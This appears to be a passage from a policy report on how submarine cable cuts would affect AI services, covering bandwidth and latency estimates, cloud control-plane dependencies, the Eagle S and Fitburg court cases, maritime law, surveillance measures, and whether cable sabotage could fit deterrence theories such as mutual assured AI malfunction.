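Other uses move more data, and often in the other direction. For *MINT*, Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026) recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with AI models and found that text moved far less data than images. The share of traffic going to the user ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the task and its stage. In Bouazizi's data, image generators returned about 13,000 bytes for each byte they received, while a model that answered questions about video clips received about 300 bytes for each byte it returned.

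Long documents add little traffic, since a 100,000-token document is only half a megabyte at about 5 bytes per token. Agents send more because they often resend the whole conversation, their instructions and descriptions of their tools each time they call the model. One personal assistant uploaded 176 kilobytes and downloaded 354 kilobytes per task, although some of this was traffic with websites and other tools.

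The table shows the bandwidth for a million users at once, assuming that the agents start a new task every 11.4 seconds, the average task time Bouazizi reports. The camera figures come from Ericsson's *The rise of uplink demand in AI-driven mobile networks* (2026).

| Use | Upload, gigabits per second | Download, gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers at 200 bytes per token | Very little | 160 |
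| Personal assistant agents | 120 | 250 |
| A mix of camera, voice and gaming services | 1,500 | 500 |
| Smart glasses at their highest rate | 10,000 | 1,250 |

The glasses would need more than the 8 terabits per second that the invented region's smallest link can carry. But submarine cables normally have equal capacity in each direction, and most regions download more than they upload. After a cut, there may therefore be more spare capacity for users to upload video to a model than for people to download films.

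GSMA Intelligence's *Beyond Download Speeds* reports that AI apps had 1.9 billion monthly users in early 2026, up from 1.1 billion a year earlier. But even in the highest of Ericsson's three scenarios, AI accounts for only 20 percent of the growth in mobile traffic by 2031. Ericsson sells network equipment and has little reason to underestimate demand, so when a cable is damaged, most of the traffic competing for the remaining capacity will probably still be ordinary video and web use.

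Some video services can tolerate lost data. In one of the 3GPP tests, two models each answered 125 multiple-choice questions about video clips while the network dropped packets at random. With up to 10 percent of packets missing, neither model's score changed by more than three answers. At 30 percent, both scored about as well as guessing would. Losses on a congested link tend to come in bursts, which the test did not cover.

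### Added delay and the model's own response time

Rerouting traffic after the Baltic cable breaks added as much as 20 milliseconds to the worst-affected round trips, and rerouting after the Red Sea breaks added 100 to 200 milliseconds. Models usually take much longer than that to answer. In tests with almost no network delay, a chat model produced its first words after 0.35 seconds, and a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, took 6.45 seconds.

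A user with a new connection typically waits for three round trips: one to open the connection, one to set up encryption and one for the request itself. Agents make many more. Bouazizi reports that average task time rose from 11.4 to 24.4 seconds on a simulated satellite link with a 680-millisecond round trip. The 13-second increase equals about 19 round trips per task. This estimate is rough because tasks took anywhere from 5 to 31 seconds even without the added delay. The next table uses 19 round trips to estimate the effect of a detour.

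| Task | No detour | 20 ms longer round trip | 200 ms longer round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First words from a chat model | 0.35 seconds | 0.41 seconds | 0.95 seconds |
| First words from a reasoning model | 6.45 seconds | 6.5 seconds | 7.05 seconds |
| Whole task by an agent | 11.4 seconds | 11.8 seconds | 15.2 seconds |

Delay matters more in spoken conversation, where an extra half second can make people talk over the machine. It also matters when someone has to guide a driverless car remotely, which Ericsson says requires latency below 100 milliseconds. These cars need this help for less than 1 percent of their operating time, and their safety-critical functions run on board.

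A congested link harms AI services more than a long one. The 3GPP tests included a simulated connection limited to 1 megabit per second, with long delays and lost packets. The chat model took 1.84 seconds to produce its first words, which is annoying but tolerable. A question about an uploaded video took almost 50 seconds to answer, up from 5.

### Control functions in another region

A data center with working chips and a good connection to its users can still be unable to serve them. Its servers rely on other systems to confirm who is making a request, translate names into network addresses, supply encryption keys and track billing. If one of these systems runs only in another region, cutting the cables between the regions can stop the data center from serving its users.

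A cloud service's control plane makes changes such as starting a server or adding a user, while separate systems do the service's everyday work. According to Amazon's guide *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1*, the control planes for identity and accounts that serve ordinary Amazon Web Services (AWS) regions worldwide are in northern Virginia. A region cut off from Virginia can keep running existing servers and checking existing users, but a customer's emergency plan may fail if it involves creating a new user or web address.

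An AWS outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 showed how far such a failure can spread. It began with DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program overwrote the database's address records with an outdated version, and another then deleted that version because it was old. This left the database's Virginia address blank, so other machines could not find it.

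Servers already running kept working, but customers could not start new ones, because the system that manages servers needed the database. Engineers restored the address in less than three hours. By then, so many servers had lost contact with the management system that their attempts to reconnect overloaded it. New servers did not work normally until 14 hours after the fault began.

Some customers also could not sign in to AWS's control website in other regions. For an hour and a half, customers in every region who used central AWS logins could not run queries on Redshift, a data-analysis service, because it had to look up users' groups in Virginia. Customers whose logins were stored in Redshift itself were unaffected.

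A software fault caused the outage, but a data center in another country would have had similar trouble if it had lost every path to Virginia. A long cut could be worse than the outage, because temporary passwords and keys expire. Some Redshift systems in Virginia failed during the outage because theirs expired, and took more than a day to recover. The requests to Virginia are small and could fit on almost any surviving link, so a data center is in danger mainly if it loses all of its links.

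Connections between regions can also spread a failure. In June 2025, a faulty policy crashed the software that authorizes requests to Google Cloud. Google manages such policies globally, according to its incident report (quoted in Willison, 2025). The outage affected more than 50 services, including the AI platform Vertex AI (BTW Media). A region already cut off from the others might have avoided the outage.

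AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026 with its own identity, billing and name-lookup systems, according to InfoQ (2026). *Design goals*, AWS's own description of the cloud, says it should run indefinitely even after "catastrophic disruption of transatlantic communications infrastructure". Even if it does, an AI service hosted there could fail because its developer checks customers' accounts on a server in California.

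### Data on the other side of the break

Companies can guard against losing data in another region by keeping a second copy. During the AWS outage, customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, but they fell behind. After a cable cut, a copy would miss every change made on the other side until the link returned. An AI assistant that answers from a company's files might then give last week's price or overlook a canceled order.

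Laws that require data to stay in one country can prevent clients from keeping a copy abroad. According to Fortune (2026), some Gulf data centers are trying to get around this by operating as "data embassies", which foreign clients can use without legally moving data out of their home country. The data still travels over the same cables, so clients could still lose access to it if those cables were cut.

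### Inference split between distant sites

A company can also divide one request between two sites. The model first reads the prompt and stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache. It then uses the cache to write the answer. If these two steps run at different sites, the first site has to send the cache to the second.

Prasanna (2026), in *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?*, calculates when this is worthwhile. With an older design, a model with 70 billion parameters produces a 10.7-gigabyte cache from a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. The second site can wait for the cache or read the prompt again:

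transfer time = cache size ÷ bandwidth

rereading time = 2 × parameters × tokens ÷ computing speed

Both times grow in proportion to prompt length, so the break-even bandwidth is the same for short and long prompts. For the older design, it is 74–111 gigabits per second. Newer models can store an eighth as much per token, which lowers the break-even bandwidth to 9–14 gigabits per second.

If damage slows a link below the break-even speed, the second site can save time by rereading the prompt. In this example, rereading takes one chip about 1.2 seconds, while waiting for the older model's cache over a 10-gigabit link would take more than 8 seconds. The company loses some computing capacity, but the service can continue as long as the second site has spare chips and receives the text of the prompt.

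Prasanna also says that users outside a data center's metropolitan area are too far away to get a response within 40 milliseconds. This seems too strict, since a signal travels 1,000 km in 5 milliseconds. Computing time is the bigger obstacle in the example, because reading the prompt alone takes 30 times as long as the 40-millisecond target.

Agents could make long-distance links much more important. A 20-step session that sometimes moves between sites could transfer 25 gigabytes of cache, even with a newer model. If ten such sessions started every second, they would need about 2 terabits per second, over 12 times as much as a million text streams at 200 bytes per token. A company could avoid most of this traffic by keeping each session at one site.

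These figures are calculations by Lightstorm, a network operator that would benefit from demand for more bandwidth, and tests are planned for late 2026. But some of the results go against its interests, such as the finding that, at ordinary chip prices, rereading a prompt costs less than moving the older model's cache.

### Countries that rent computing abroad

A country that uses models hosted abroad loses access to them if its last link fails. This is a realistic risk for places like Tonga, which has one cable. Countries with several routes are more likely to have slow service than to lose it entirely, and text would be among the easiest things to keep running.

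Jain (2026), in *Asia can't afford a 'cloudless' day*, imagines a sudden halt in which payments stall and AI applications lose their data. Jain is an executive at Tata Communications, which sells network capacity. He cites the 2025 Red Sea cable breaks as a warning, but they mostly slowed traffic. Azure, for instance, stayed available that September over longer routes. A total halt across a large, well-connected country would require far more damage, or the loss of a control function that many services share.

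When cables are cut, whether users can still reach an AI service depends more on where the model runs than on who owns it. An American company can serve Indian users without submarine cables if the model and its control functions both run in a Mumbai data center. If the model runs in Europe, every request depends on the long-distance connection between India and Europe.

### Gulf states that plan to sell computing

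The Gulf states have the opposite problem, because they are building far more computing capacity than their own populations are likely to need. Steptoe considers Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait the most exposed to cable damage in the Strait of Hormuz.

Text exports would need little bandwidth. At the output rate used above, the 2 million H100 equivalents projected for the Stargate site in the UAE could produce 125 million tokens per second. Sending them at 400 bytes each would take 400 gigabits per second, which is Jain's baseline for AI connections today. Smaller models produce more tokens per chip, so the bandwidth needed could be several times higher, but the Gulf's land links could plausibly still carry it.

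Customers who rent chips to process video or train their own models would need much more bandwidth, since they have to move large amounts of data. They might also go elsewhere after one long outage, or because they feared one. A Gulf operator that lost its foreign customers could use the chips for its own training runs but would still lose their rental income.

Iran has less to lose in such a contest. Steptoe cites Iran's long internet blackout as evidence that it can go without connections for extended periods, while a country that sells computing needs to stay connected.

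### Meta's "really expensive warehouses"

Alex Aime, who manages network investments at Meta, told CNBC in 2025 that data centers without connectivity are "really expensive warehouses". *Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era* quotes him to support its case for protecting submarine cables, but inserts "via undersea cables" in brackets, which makes the claim narrower and harder to defend.

A data center that serves the public sits idle if it loses every link, at least until its operators find other work for it. But if the United States lost all its submarine cables, its data centers could still serve Americans over land, including the government. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) counts more than 440 high-impact uses of AI in the public sector. The same report names power failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks as the most acute threats to AI data centers, not damage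 to cables.

Companies can also place copies of their models near foreign users. Copying the files in advance is easy, even for a very large model, but having enough chips in each place is harder. AWS gives the example of a service that needs six servers and runs in three separate zones. To survive the loss of any one zone without starting new servers, it has to run nine. AI chips are expensive to keep in reserve, and a developer may not want to store its most valuable model in a country where someone might steal it.

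A government or company that cannot get such a copy can run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. Nguyen and colleagues ran a compressed version of Qwen 3.5, with 122 billion parameters, on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. At 4 bits per parameter, the model is about 61 gigabytes. Tonga could have downloaded it after the eruption in a little over half an hour if the telecom company had used all its satellite capacity for the download.

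A desktop computer running an open-weight model can serve only a few people at a time, and open-weight models are generally less capable than the best closed ones. A hospital could still use one to summarize records or translate for a patient while the cables were down. A bank whose customer service relied on thousands of AI agents running on a closed model abroad would need its own data center, already equipped and tested, to keep them working.

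## Accident or sabotage: evidence, courts and deniability

A broken cable interrupts an AI service the same way whether a ship's crew was careless or following orders. Governments need to know which it was before they can respond. They can prosecute a careless crew, but they can hold a foreign state responsible only if they show that it was behind the damage.

An accident is damage that happens even though the crew took reasonable care. Negligence is a failure to take that care, for example by sailing with an anchor brake that no longer grips. Sabotage is deliberate damage. Gray-zone action is hostile state action kept below the level of open armed attack, and it is often deniable. To prove that a cable break was gray-zone action, investigators must show that someone meant to cause it and that a government directed them.

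### Evidence of intent

Investigators usually start with ship tracks. Most large ships broadcast their position by radio, which shows which ships were crossing a cable when it failed. A furrow in the seabed can confirm that a particular ship was dragging something. This evidence identifies the ship but does not show whether the crew meant to damage the cable.

Investigators can learn more about motive from the anchor gear. Worn-out brakes suggest neglect. If the gear works and the anchor was up when the ship left port, someone probably released it. The crew's conduct matters too, especially when the ship slowed down or the coast guard called. The best evidence of a state's involvement would be an order, a payment or a witness, but investigators rarely find any.

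A long anchor drag is weak evidence of sabotage by itself, because careless crews also drag anchors a long way. Suppose one anchor drag in 20 is deliberate, and drags of 90 km or more are three times as common among deliberate drags than among accidental ones. A long drag then raises the probability of sabotage from 5 percent to 14 percent. If working anchor gear is ten times as common in deliberate cases, and the two clues are independent, finding both raises the probability to 61 percent. These ratios are invented, and nobody has enough solved cases to measure the real ones.

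### The Eagle S charges

In August 2025 Finnish prosecutors charged the captain and two officers of the Eagle S, the tanker suspected of damaging five cables on Christmas Day 2024. According to the charges, set out in the Helsinki District Court's *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025), the anchor fell because its securing gear failed. The brake was worn out and the chain stopper was loose. Someone had tried to hold the stopper's latch down with a turnbuckle, but a corroded pin in that repair snapped. A steel backup cable was rusty and attached to the wrong part of the machinery.

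The prosecutors called the damage intentional but did not allege that the officers set out to break cables, according to the court's press release, *Käräjäoikeuden ratkaisu Eagle S -alukseen liittyvässä rikosasiassa* (Helsingin käräjäoikeus, 2025). The prosecutors argued that the faults were visible to the naked eye, so the officers must have thought it at least likely that the anchor would fall and do serious damage.

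The charges give this timeline, in Finnish time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:26 p.m. | The anchor damages the EstLink 2 power cable |
| 3:20 p.m. | Finnish authorities ask about the anchors, and the ship replies that both are up and secured |
| 6:04 p.m. | The first data cable is damaged |
| 6:31 to 6:44 p.m. | Three more data cables are damaged |
| About 6:50 p.m. | The crew raises the anchor chain on Finnish orders |

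All four data cables broke within 40 minutes of each other, more than five and a half hours after the power cable. If someone on board had checked the anchor after the call at 3:20, the crew would have had over two and a half hours to raise it before it reached the first data cable.

The officers denied wrongdoing. The two ranked below the captain said they had no reason to doubt the chief engineer, who had blamed the loss of speed on mechanical problems. The first officer added that nobody on the bridge could see the anchor fall and that the ship had answered the Finnish call in good faith. Kapoor (2025), in *Finland*, reports that a prosecutor asked at the start of the trial how a crew could drag an anchor for 90 km without anyone noticing. Everyone agreed that the ship had slowed, so the dispute was over how hard the officers should have looked for the cause.

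The owners of the EstLink 2 power cable asked the court for €55.3 million in repair costs and €50 million in lost income. Elisa sought about €287,000 for its two data cables, roughly half a percent of the EstLink 2 repair costs.

### Dismissal and appeal

On 3 October 2025 the district court dismissed the case without deciding whether the officers were guilty, because it found that Finland had no jurisdiction to try them.

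The damage happened in Finland's exclusive economic zone. A coastal state controls fishing and seabed resources there, but foreign ships keep much of the freedom they have on the high seas. Under Article 97 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the flag state, where the ship is registered, or the accused person's own country may prosecute crew over a collision or "any other incident of navigation" in those waters. The district court decided that dragging an anchor across cables was such an incident, so only the Cook Islands, where the Eagle S was registered, and Georgia and India, the officers' home countries, could prosecute.

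The Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed most of this decision on 27 August 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) explains that the court first held that, under Finnish law, the alleged crime had taken place in Finland because its effects reached the country, although it had also taken place in the Cook Islands. The court then considered whether the law of the sea prevented Finland from applying its own law.

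According to Martin (2026), in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*, the court accepted that the anchor's first fall could have been an accident. But it held that Article 97 did not protect the crew's conduct after they gave Finnish authorities a false answer on a call and sailed on. Martin writes that the ship covered about 90 km after that call. According to the charges, the whole drag was 90 km, which is more likely, because covering that distance in the three and a half hours after the call would have required almost 14 knots, a high speed for a tanker dragging an anchor.

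This reasoning may make the most expensive damage, the break in the power cable, the hardest to prosecute. The four data cables broke after the call, but the power cable broke almost three hours before it, when the court's distinction still favored the crew.

An early radio call is also important as evidence. A crew that breaks several cables before anyone contacts them can more easily claim that the whole episode was an accident than a crew the coast guard has already asked about the anchor.

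The appeals court returned the case to the district court, but the three officers had already left Finland. At the end of October, Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026) reported an application to the Supreme Court for leave to appeal. Even if Finland keeps jurisdiction, a conviction would have little practical effect unless the officers return or another country enforces it.

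### The Fitburg conviction

On 5 November 2026, the Helsinki District Court convicted two of the Fitburg's crew. It sentenced the Russian captain to three and a half years in prison and the Azerbaijani boatswain, who supervised the deck crew, to two years and ten months. *Olivatko Suomenlahden kaapelivauriot vahinko, tahallinen teko vai seurausta piilevästä teknisestä viasta?* (Perälä, 2026) lists three explanations for the cable damage from the trial's closing statements: an accident, a deliberate act or a hidden technical fault.

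The Fitburg's anchor lock worked, an important difference from the Eagle S case, and its anchors were up when it left St. Petersburg. Perälä (2026) reports in *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista* that the furrow on the seabed followed the ship's course back to the edge of Russian waters. The anchor must therefore have gone down after the ship left port but before it left Russian waters.

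| Evidence | Eagle S | Fitburg |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor gear | Worn out and badly repaired, according to the charges | Working lock |
| Length of the drag | About 90 km | About 130 km |
| Conduct after the first call | Wrong answer, then about three and a half hours of sailing | About two hours of sailing |
| Did prosecutors allege that the captain had the anchor lowered? | No | No |
| Status | Returned to the district court, leave to appeal sought | Two convictions, captain to appeal |

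Prosecutors did not allege that the boatswain helped lower the anchor either. The court convicted the two men because it found they must have known the anchor was down and still let the ship continue. Demokraatti reports that the court also considered the act an attempt to cause society as much damage as possible, and attributed the limited damage to chance. The reported evidence supports the finding about knowledge more directly than the finding about purpose, because nobody has publicly identified who released the anchor or why.

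gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (2026) translates the offense as "aggravated sabotage". It is the same Finnish offense with which prosecutors charged the Eagle S officers, whom nobody accused of breaking cables on purpose. The translation of the Eagle S judgment calls it aggravated criminal mischief. Readers should therefore not take the word "sabotage" in an English headline as proof of a plot.

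Both defendants deny wrongdoing and dispute Finland's jurisdiction. The court held that it could try them because the crimes were intentional and had effects in Finland, according to CircleID's *Finnish Court Jails Two Ship Crew Members for Baltic Sea Cable Damage*. Jurisdiction therefore depends partly on guilt, and a court may have to hear much of the evidence about intent before it knows whether it has jurisdiction.

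The two men also have to pay about €1.9 million in damages between them, and the captain owes another €85,000. Finland has released the ship. If a government did order the damage, the verdict has done it almost no harm, because the sailors bear the punishment and the government can hire others.

### Two readings of the Baltic damage

Some officials and analysts see the Baltic damage as part of a Russian campaign. The Fitburg verdict is their best evidence, because a court examined the anchor gear and rejected the innocent explanations. They can also point to the number of incidents since 2023 and to Russia's motive for pressuring countries that support Ukraine. Damage that costs little to cause and is easy to deny would suit that purpose even if it barely slowed the internet, because each incident forces Finland and its neighbors to spend money on patrols and repairs.

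The other view is that most of the damage came from bad seamanship on badly maintained ships. Martin reports that officials from several countries on the North and Baltic seas say their governments are increasingly confident that the incidents were accidents and that the Kremlin did not direct them. The officials spoke before the Fitburg verdict. The corroded gear on the Eagle S fits this view well. So does the 2008 drag off Sicily, which was 300 km long, more than twice the length of the Fitburg's, and happened long before the present tensions.

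Russia's "shadow fleet" of up to 1,000 aging ships, which carry sanctioned goods under other countries' flags, could explain why accidents have become more frequent. More old, poorly maintained ships would mean more dragged anchors, even if nobody ordered sabotage. A voyage from a Russian port is also weak evidence of sabotage in the Gulf of Finland, because much of the traffic there sails to or from Russia.

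The earlier incidents in which Chinese ships were suspected don't settle whether the damage was accident or sabotage. China has said the Newnew Polar Bear damaged the Balticconnector pipeline by accident in a storm. Swedish accident investigators could not determine whether the Yi Peng 3 had lowered its anchor on purpose in November 2024.

The evidence favors judging each case separately. Negligence better explains the Eagle S case, at least the anchor's fall, while the Fitburg case was more likely deliberate. There is no public proof that Moscow ordered either. A state could also exploit accidents it did not cause, since its rivals would still have to wonder whether the next one was deliberate.

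### Taiwan and the limits of flag-state justice

Taiwan convicted a captain much faster. In February 2025 the Hong Tai 58, a Togo-registered cargo ship with a Chinese crew, damaged a cable between Taiwan and its Penghu islands. In June a Tainan court found the captain guilty of damaging it intentionally, which he denied, and sentenced him to three years in prison. The damage happened within Taiwan's territorial waters, so the court could apply ordinary criminal law without the dispute over Article 97 that delayed the Eagle S case. The conviction did not establish that the Chinese government had ordered the damage.

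Location will often matter because more than half of submarine cable faults happen outside territorial waters, mostly in exclusive economic zones, where a coastal state's right to prosecute is less certain. The Finnish rulings do not bind courts in other countries.

Article 113 of the same convention requires every state to make it a crime for its ships or citizens to break a cable willfully or through culpable negligence. The system works only if the flag state passes such a law and enforces it. Hong Kong, where the Newnew Polar Bear was registered, charged its captain in May 2025, 19 months after the damage. Many shipowners register their ships in countries they have little other connection to, and those countries may have neither the investigators nor the interest to pursue a case abroad. After a court dismissed the Eagle S case, Henrik Ringbom, a Finnish professor of maritime law, warned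 that ships with an indifferent flag state could keep breaking cables without consequences.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets warships board foreign vessels on the high seas for a few reasons, such as suspected piracy, but not for suspected cable damage. When Finnish authorities suspected the Eagle S of damaging cables, they urged it to enter Finland's territorial waters and boarded it there. A treaty from 1884 lets the warships of its member states check the papers of a ship suspected of breaking a cable. The US Navy relied on it in 1959 to board a Soviet trawler after breaks in several transatlantic cables off Newfoundland.

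The United States implemented the 1884 treaty with an 1888 law whose penalties remain in the federal code. Willfully breaking a submarine cable carries a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison, and breaking one through negligence carries up to $500 and three months. The larger fine is about a quarter of one percent of the damages in the Fitburg case, and on their own these fines would not deter a shipping company, let alone a government. However, general sentencing rules may allow higher fines, and cable owners can sue for their losses. Another federal law provides up to ten years in prison for willful damage to communication lines used for military or civil defense.

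### Whether a cut can count as an armed attack

Under the UN Charter, a country may use force in self-defense if an armed attack occurs. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, count as armed attacks. Breaking one or two cables that operators can route around would very probably not qualify. There would be a stronger case if the damage killed people, for example by disabling emergency services across a country, or if it was part of a coordinated operation that blinded a country's defenses just before an invasion.

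NATO's mutual defense commitment may not cover cables damaged outside members' territory. Article 5 of its treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but Article 6 limits this mainly to attacks on members' territory and on their forces, ships and aircraft in certain areas. A privately owned cable in an exclusive economic zone does not clearly fall into any of these categories. After the Nord Stream explosions in September 2022, NATO warned that its members would answer a deliberate attack on their critical infrastructure with a united response, but it did not promise a military one.

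The victim would also have to attribute the damage to a state. In general, a state is responsible for the actions of private individuals if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. The Fitburg verdict does not come close to meeting that standard, because it concerns what two sailors knew. A government with weaker evidence can still impose sanctions, expel diplomats or publish its evidence. Deniability therefore protects an attacker most against military retaliation, which requires both a grave attack and good evidence of who ordered it.

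The 1884 treaty on undersea cables expressly does not restrict the actions of countries at war. Britain cut Germany's Atlantic telegraph cables within hours of entering the First World War.

### Norway and Perth in 2026

Allied governments say they disrupted a Russian submersible exercise near Svalbard, off Norway, in spring 2026. The exercise is good evidence that Russia wants to be able to damage cables in deep water, where a dragged anchor would be little use. It does not show who caused any earlier break, and armed forces also practice operations they never carry out. The allies' claim of success is hard to test because outsiders cannot know what the submersibles would have done without interference.

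The August 2026 incident near Perth, Australia, differs in that a cable was actually damaged. The date and place are not enough to establish the cause. A finding of sabotage would need the same kinds of evidence that the Finnish courts considered, starting with a ship's track across the damage and the state of its anchor. Without that evidence, an accident is the better starting assumption in Australia as elsewhere, since most cable faults are accidental.

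### Do patrols work?

NATO began a patrol mission called Baltic Sentry on 14 January 2025, using warships, aircraft and naval drones. The cable between Latvia and Sweden broke less than two weeks later, and the next of the five Baltic incidents came eleven months after that, on 31 December. Five incidents are too few to show whether patrols deter anyone. A longer gap of 13 months, between October 2023 and November 2024, occurred before the mission existed.

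There is better evidence that surveillance limits the damage once a ship is dragging its anchor. The Fitburg's crew raised the anchor only after Finnish authorities noticed it and contacted the ship. In the Eagle S case, the appeals court found that only Finland's intervention had prevented damage to more cables. But the Eagle S broke four cables after the first call, and the Fitburg sailed on for about two hours. After calling a ship, authorities may need to demand proof that the anchor is up and have a helicopter or patrol ship ready in case the crew does not cooperate. Finland practiced boarding a ship in September 2026.

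Sensors could give earlier warning. In distributed acoustic sensing, equipment on shore sends laser pulses down a fiber and measures the light scattered back. Vibrations stretch the fiber slightly and change the returning light, so operators can detect a dragging anchor and estimate where it is. On a long submarine cable, the method usually works only as far as the first repeater. Operators can monitor longer stretches by watching for changes in the light that reaches the far end, but this locates a disturbance less precisely.

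Suppose a sensor detects an anchor 2 km from a cable, on a ship moving at 8 knots. The ship will reach the cable in eight minutes, which is enough time for a radio call, but a patrol ship 50 km away would need almost an hour at 30 knots. The crew might also need more than eight minutes to stop and raise the anchor. So the sensor would probably do more to protect the next cable along the ship's path than the one it is attached to. When the Eagle S damage occurred, almost three hours passed between the first break and the first call, so a faster alarm could have made a large difference.

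Sensing and ship tracking are weaker against a careful attacker. A ship can switch off its position signal or broadcast a false one, and a submersible does not broadcast at all. Sensing also produces false alarms in busy waters, where fishing boats and anchored ships disturb the seabed every day.

### Licenses and inspections

Governments can also set conditions before they let a cable come ashore. The United States has required a license for this since 1921. Its communications regulator tightened the rules in August 2025, with a presumption against applicants controlled by foreign adversaries, limits on certain equipment, and requirements for security plans.

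Such rules can change where cables go. After US security agencies objected in 2020 to the Hong Kong branch of the Pacific Light Cable Network, its backers, Google and Meta, used the system to reach Taiwan and the Philippines instead. That reduced the risk of espionage and of dependence on a landing station in Chinese territory, but not the risk of damage from anchors. A license condition requiring a separate seabed route or a tested backup would help more against physical damage, but regulators would have to weigh that against the higher cost of the cable.

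Ship inspections can find faulty anchor equipment before it damages a cable. Finland's transport agency examined the Eagle S after the damage and detained it on 8 January 2025 until its owner repaired the most serious faults. An inspection before the voyage could have found the worn brake and corroded pin. But the tanker was sailing from the Russian port of Ust-Luga to the Mediterranean, and no country whose cables it crossed had a routine opportunity to inspect it on the way.

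## Could cutting cables hold back a rival's AI program? The argument premise by premise

A state that could cut cables without being blamed would still need reason to think the damage would slow its rival's AI. The best-known theory of AI sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It holds that states can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The theory focuses on hacking and attacks on data centers, so applying its logic to cable cutting requires several more premises.

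### MAIM and its critics

Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. The first state to have it might be able to overpower all its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to success, and that a state expecting sabotage would have less reason to race. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens sabotage before a project is finished rather than retaliation after an attack.

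The paper describes a ladder of escalation from espionage through covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. It recommends building data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. It says that it is describing a situation that may soon exist, and that it is not calling for attacks.

The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

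Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI progress has no moment as unmistakable as a missile launch, and that a state may not know who sabotaged its program. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, worries that a state could miss a rival's breakthrough, or mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it.

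In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough probabilities for each step of the theory. He estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China expected this, he sees a 60 percent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent.

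Communication links are almost absent from this debate. The deterrence chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* does not mention cables, and neither do the critiques by Arnold, MIRI, and Wildeford and Delaney, or the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja. The ladder in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) runs from cyberattacks and model poisoning to destroying data centers and chip supply chains, and it does not include cables either. The exception is Delaney's essay, which lists cutting fiber-optic cables as one example of unattributed sabotage, a step above cyberattacks and a step below assassinating researchers. It does not estimate how much delay the cuts would cause.

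### Why a state might want a milder rung

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage covertly, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation it calls dangerously unstable. A government would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear-armed rival. Cutting cables might seem to offer an option in between, because better computer security cannot protect a cable and the attack leaves the data center standing.

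The argument needs six premises:

1. The rival's AI program depends on links that an attacker can cut.
2. The attacker can cut enough of them at once.
3. The loss lasts long enough to matter.
4. A cut is less likely to start a war than a strike on a data center, because it kills no one and leaves the chips intact.
5. The attacker suffers less than the target.
6. The threat is clear enough to make the rival change course.

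The argument works only if all six premises are true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the argument would have a 26 percent chance of holding. But the premises are not independent, and some steps that would strengthen one weaken another.

### Premise 1: the program depends on its links

*Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era* claims that the resilience of undersea cables limits how much the US can achieve in AI. It cites the roughly $371 billion that large US cloud companies spent on data centers and computing in 2025, much of which would earn little if customers could not reach the machines.

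A better reason to accept the premise is that an AI program involves more than one large training run. Researchers in one city test ideas on chips in another, and usually run many small experiments before they commit to a big one. If they lose their connection to the chips, the experiments already running may finish, but nobody can read the results or start new ones. A company could move its researchers to the data center campus, but that would take time.

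But most of these links are on land and within one country. An attacker who cut every submarine cable to the United States would hurt American AI companies' foreign sales, but their researchers would still be connected to their chips. A prepared campus can also keep training without any outside links.

Few campuses have prepared for cable cuts, and companies increasingly combine several sites. Both points support the premise, but preparation costs little compared with the data center itself.

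Cutting cables is a particularly poor way to hold back the recursion that MAIM is chiefly meant to deter. AI systems that do research without people can run on the same campus as the chips they experiment on, and they don't need an office in another city or paying customers abroad. Unless the recursion is spread over several sites, the project that rivals would fear most may be among the least dependent on outside links.

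### Premise 2: the attacker can cut enough of them

Networks with many cables can still have few separate routes, and satellites could not replace a large group of cables. *Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era* says there is "no backup plan" for losing a significant number of the twenty or so cables between Europe and North America.

But a few surviving links can be enough for AI. Suppose a site has ten separate routes, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of breaking each one. If the attempts are independent, the attacker breaks all ten only about 35 percent of the time. Otherwise the site keeps at least one link, which may be able to carry text answers, engineers' commands, and the updates of a training method designed for low bandwidth.

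Partial damage would still slow a synchronous run that had no such method ready, so the attacker may not need to isolate an unprepared target completely. But the attacker would have to know how the target's engineers had arranged the work. Companies rarely publish that, and engineers can change it after the first attack.

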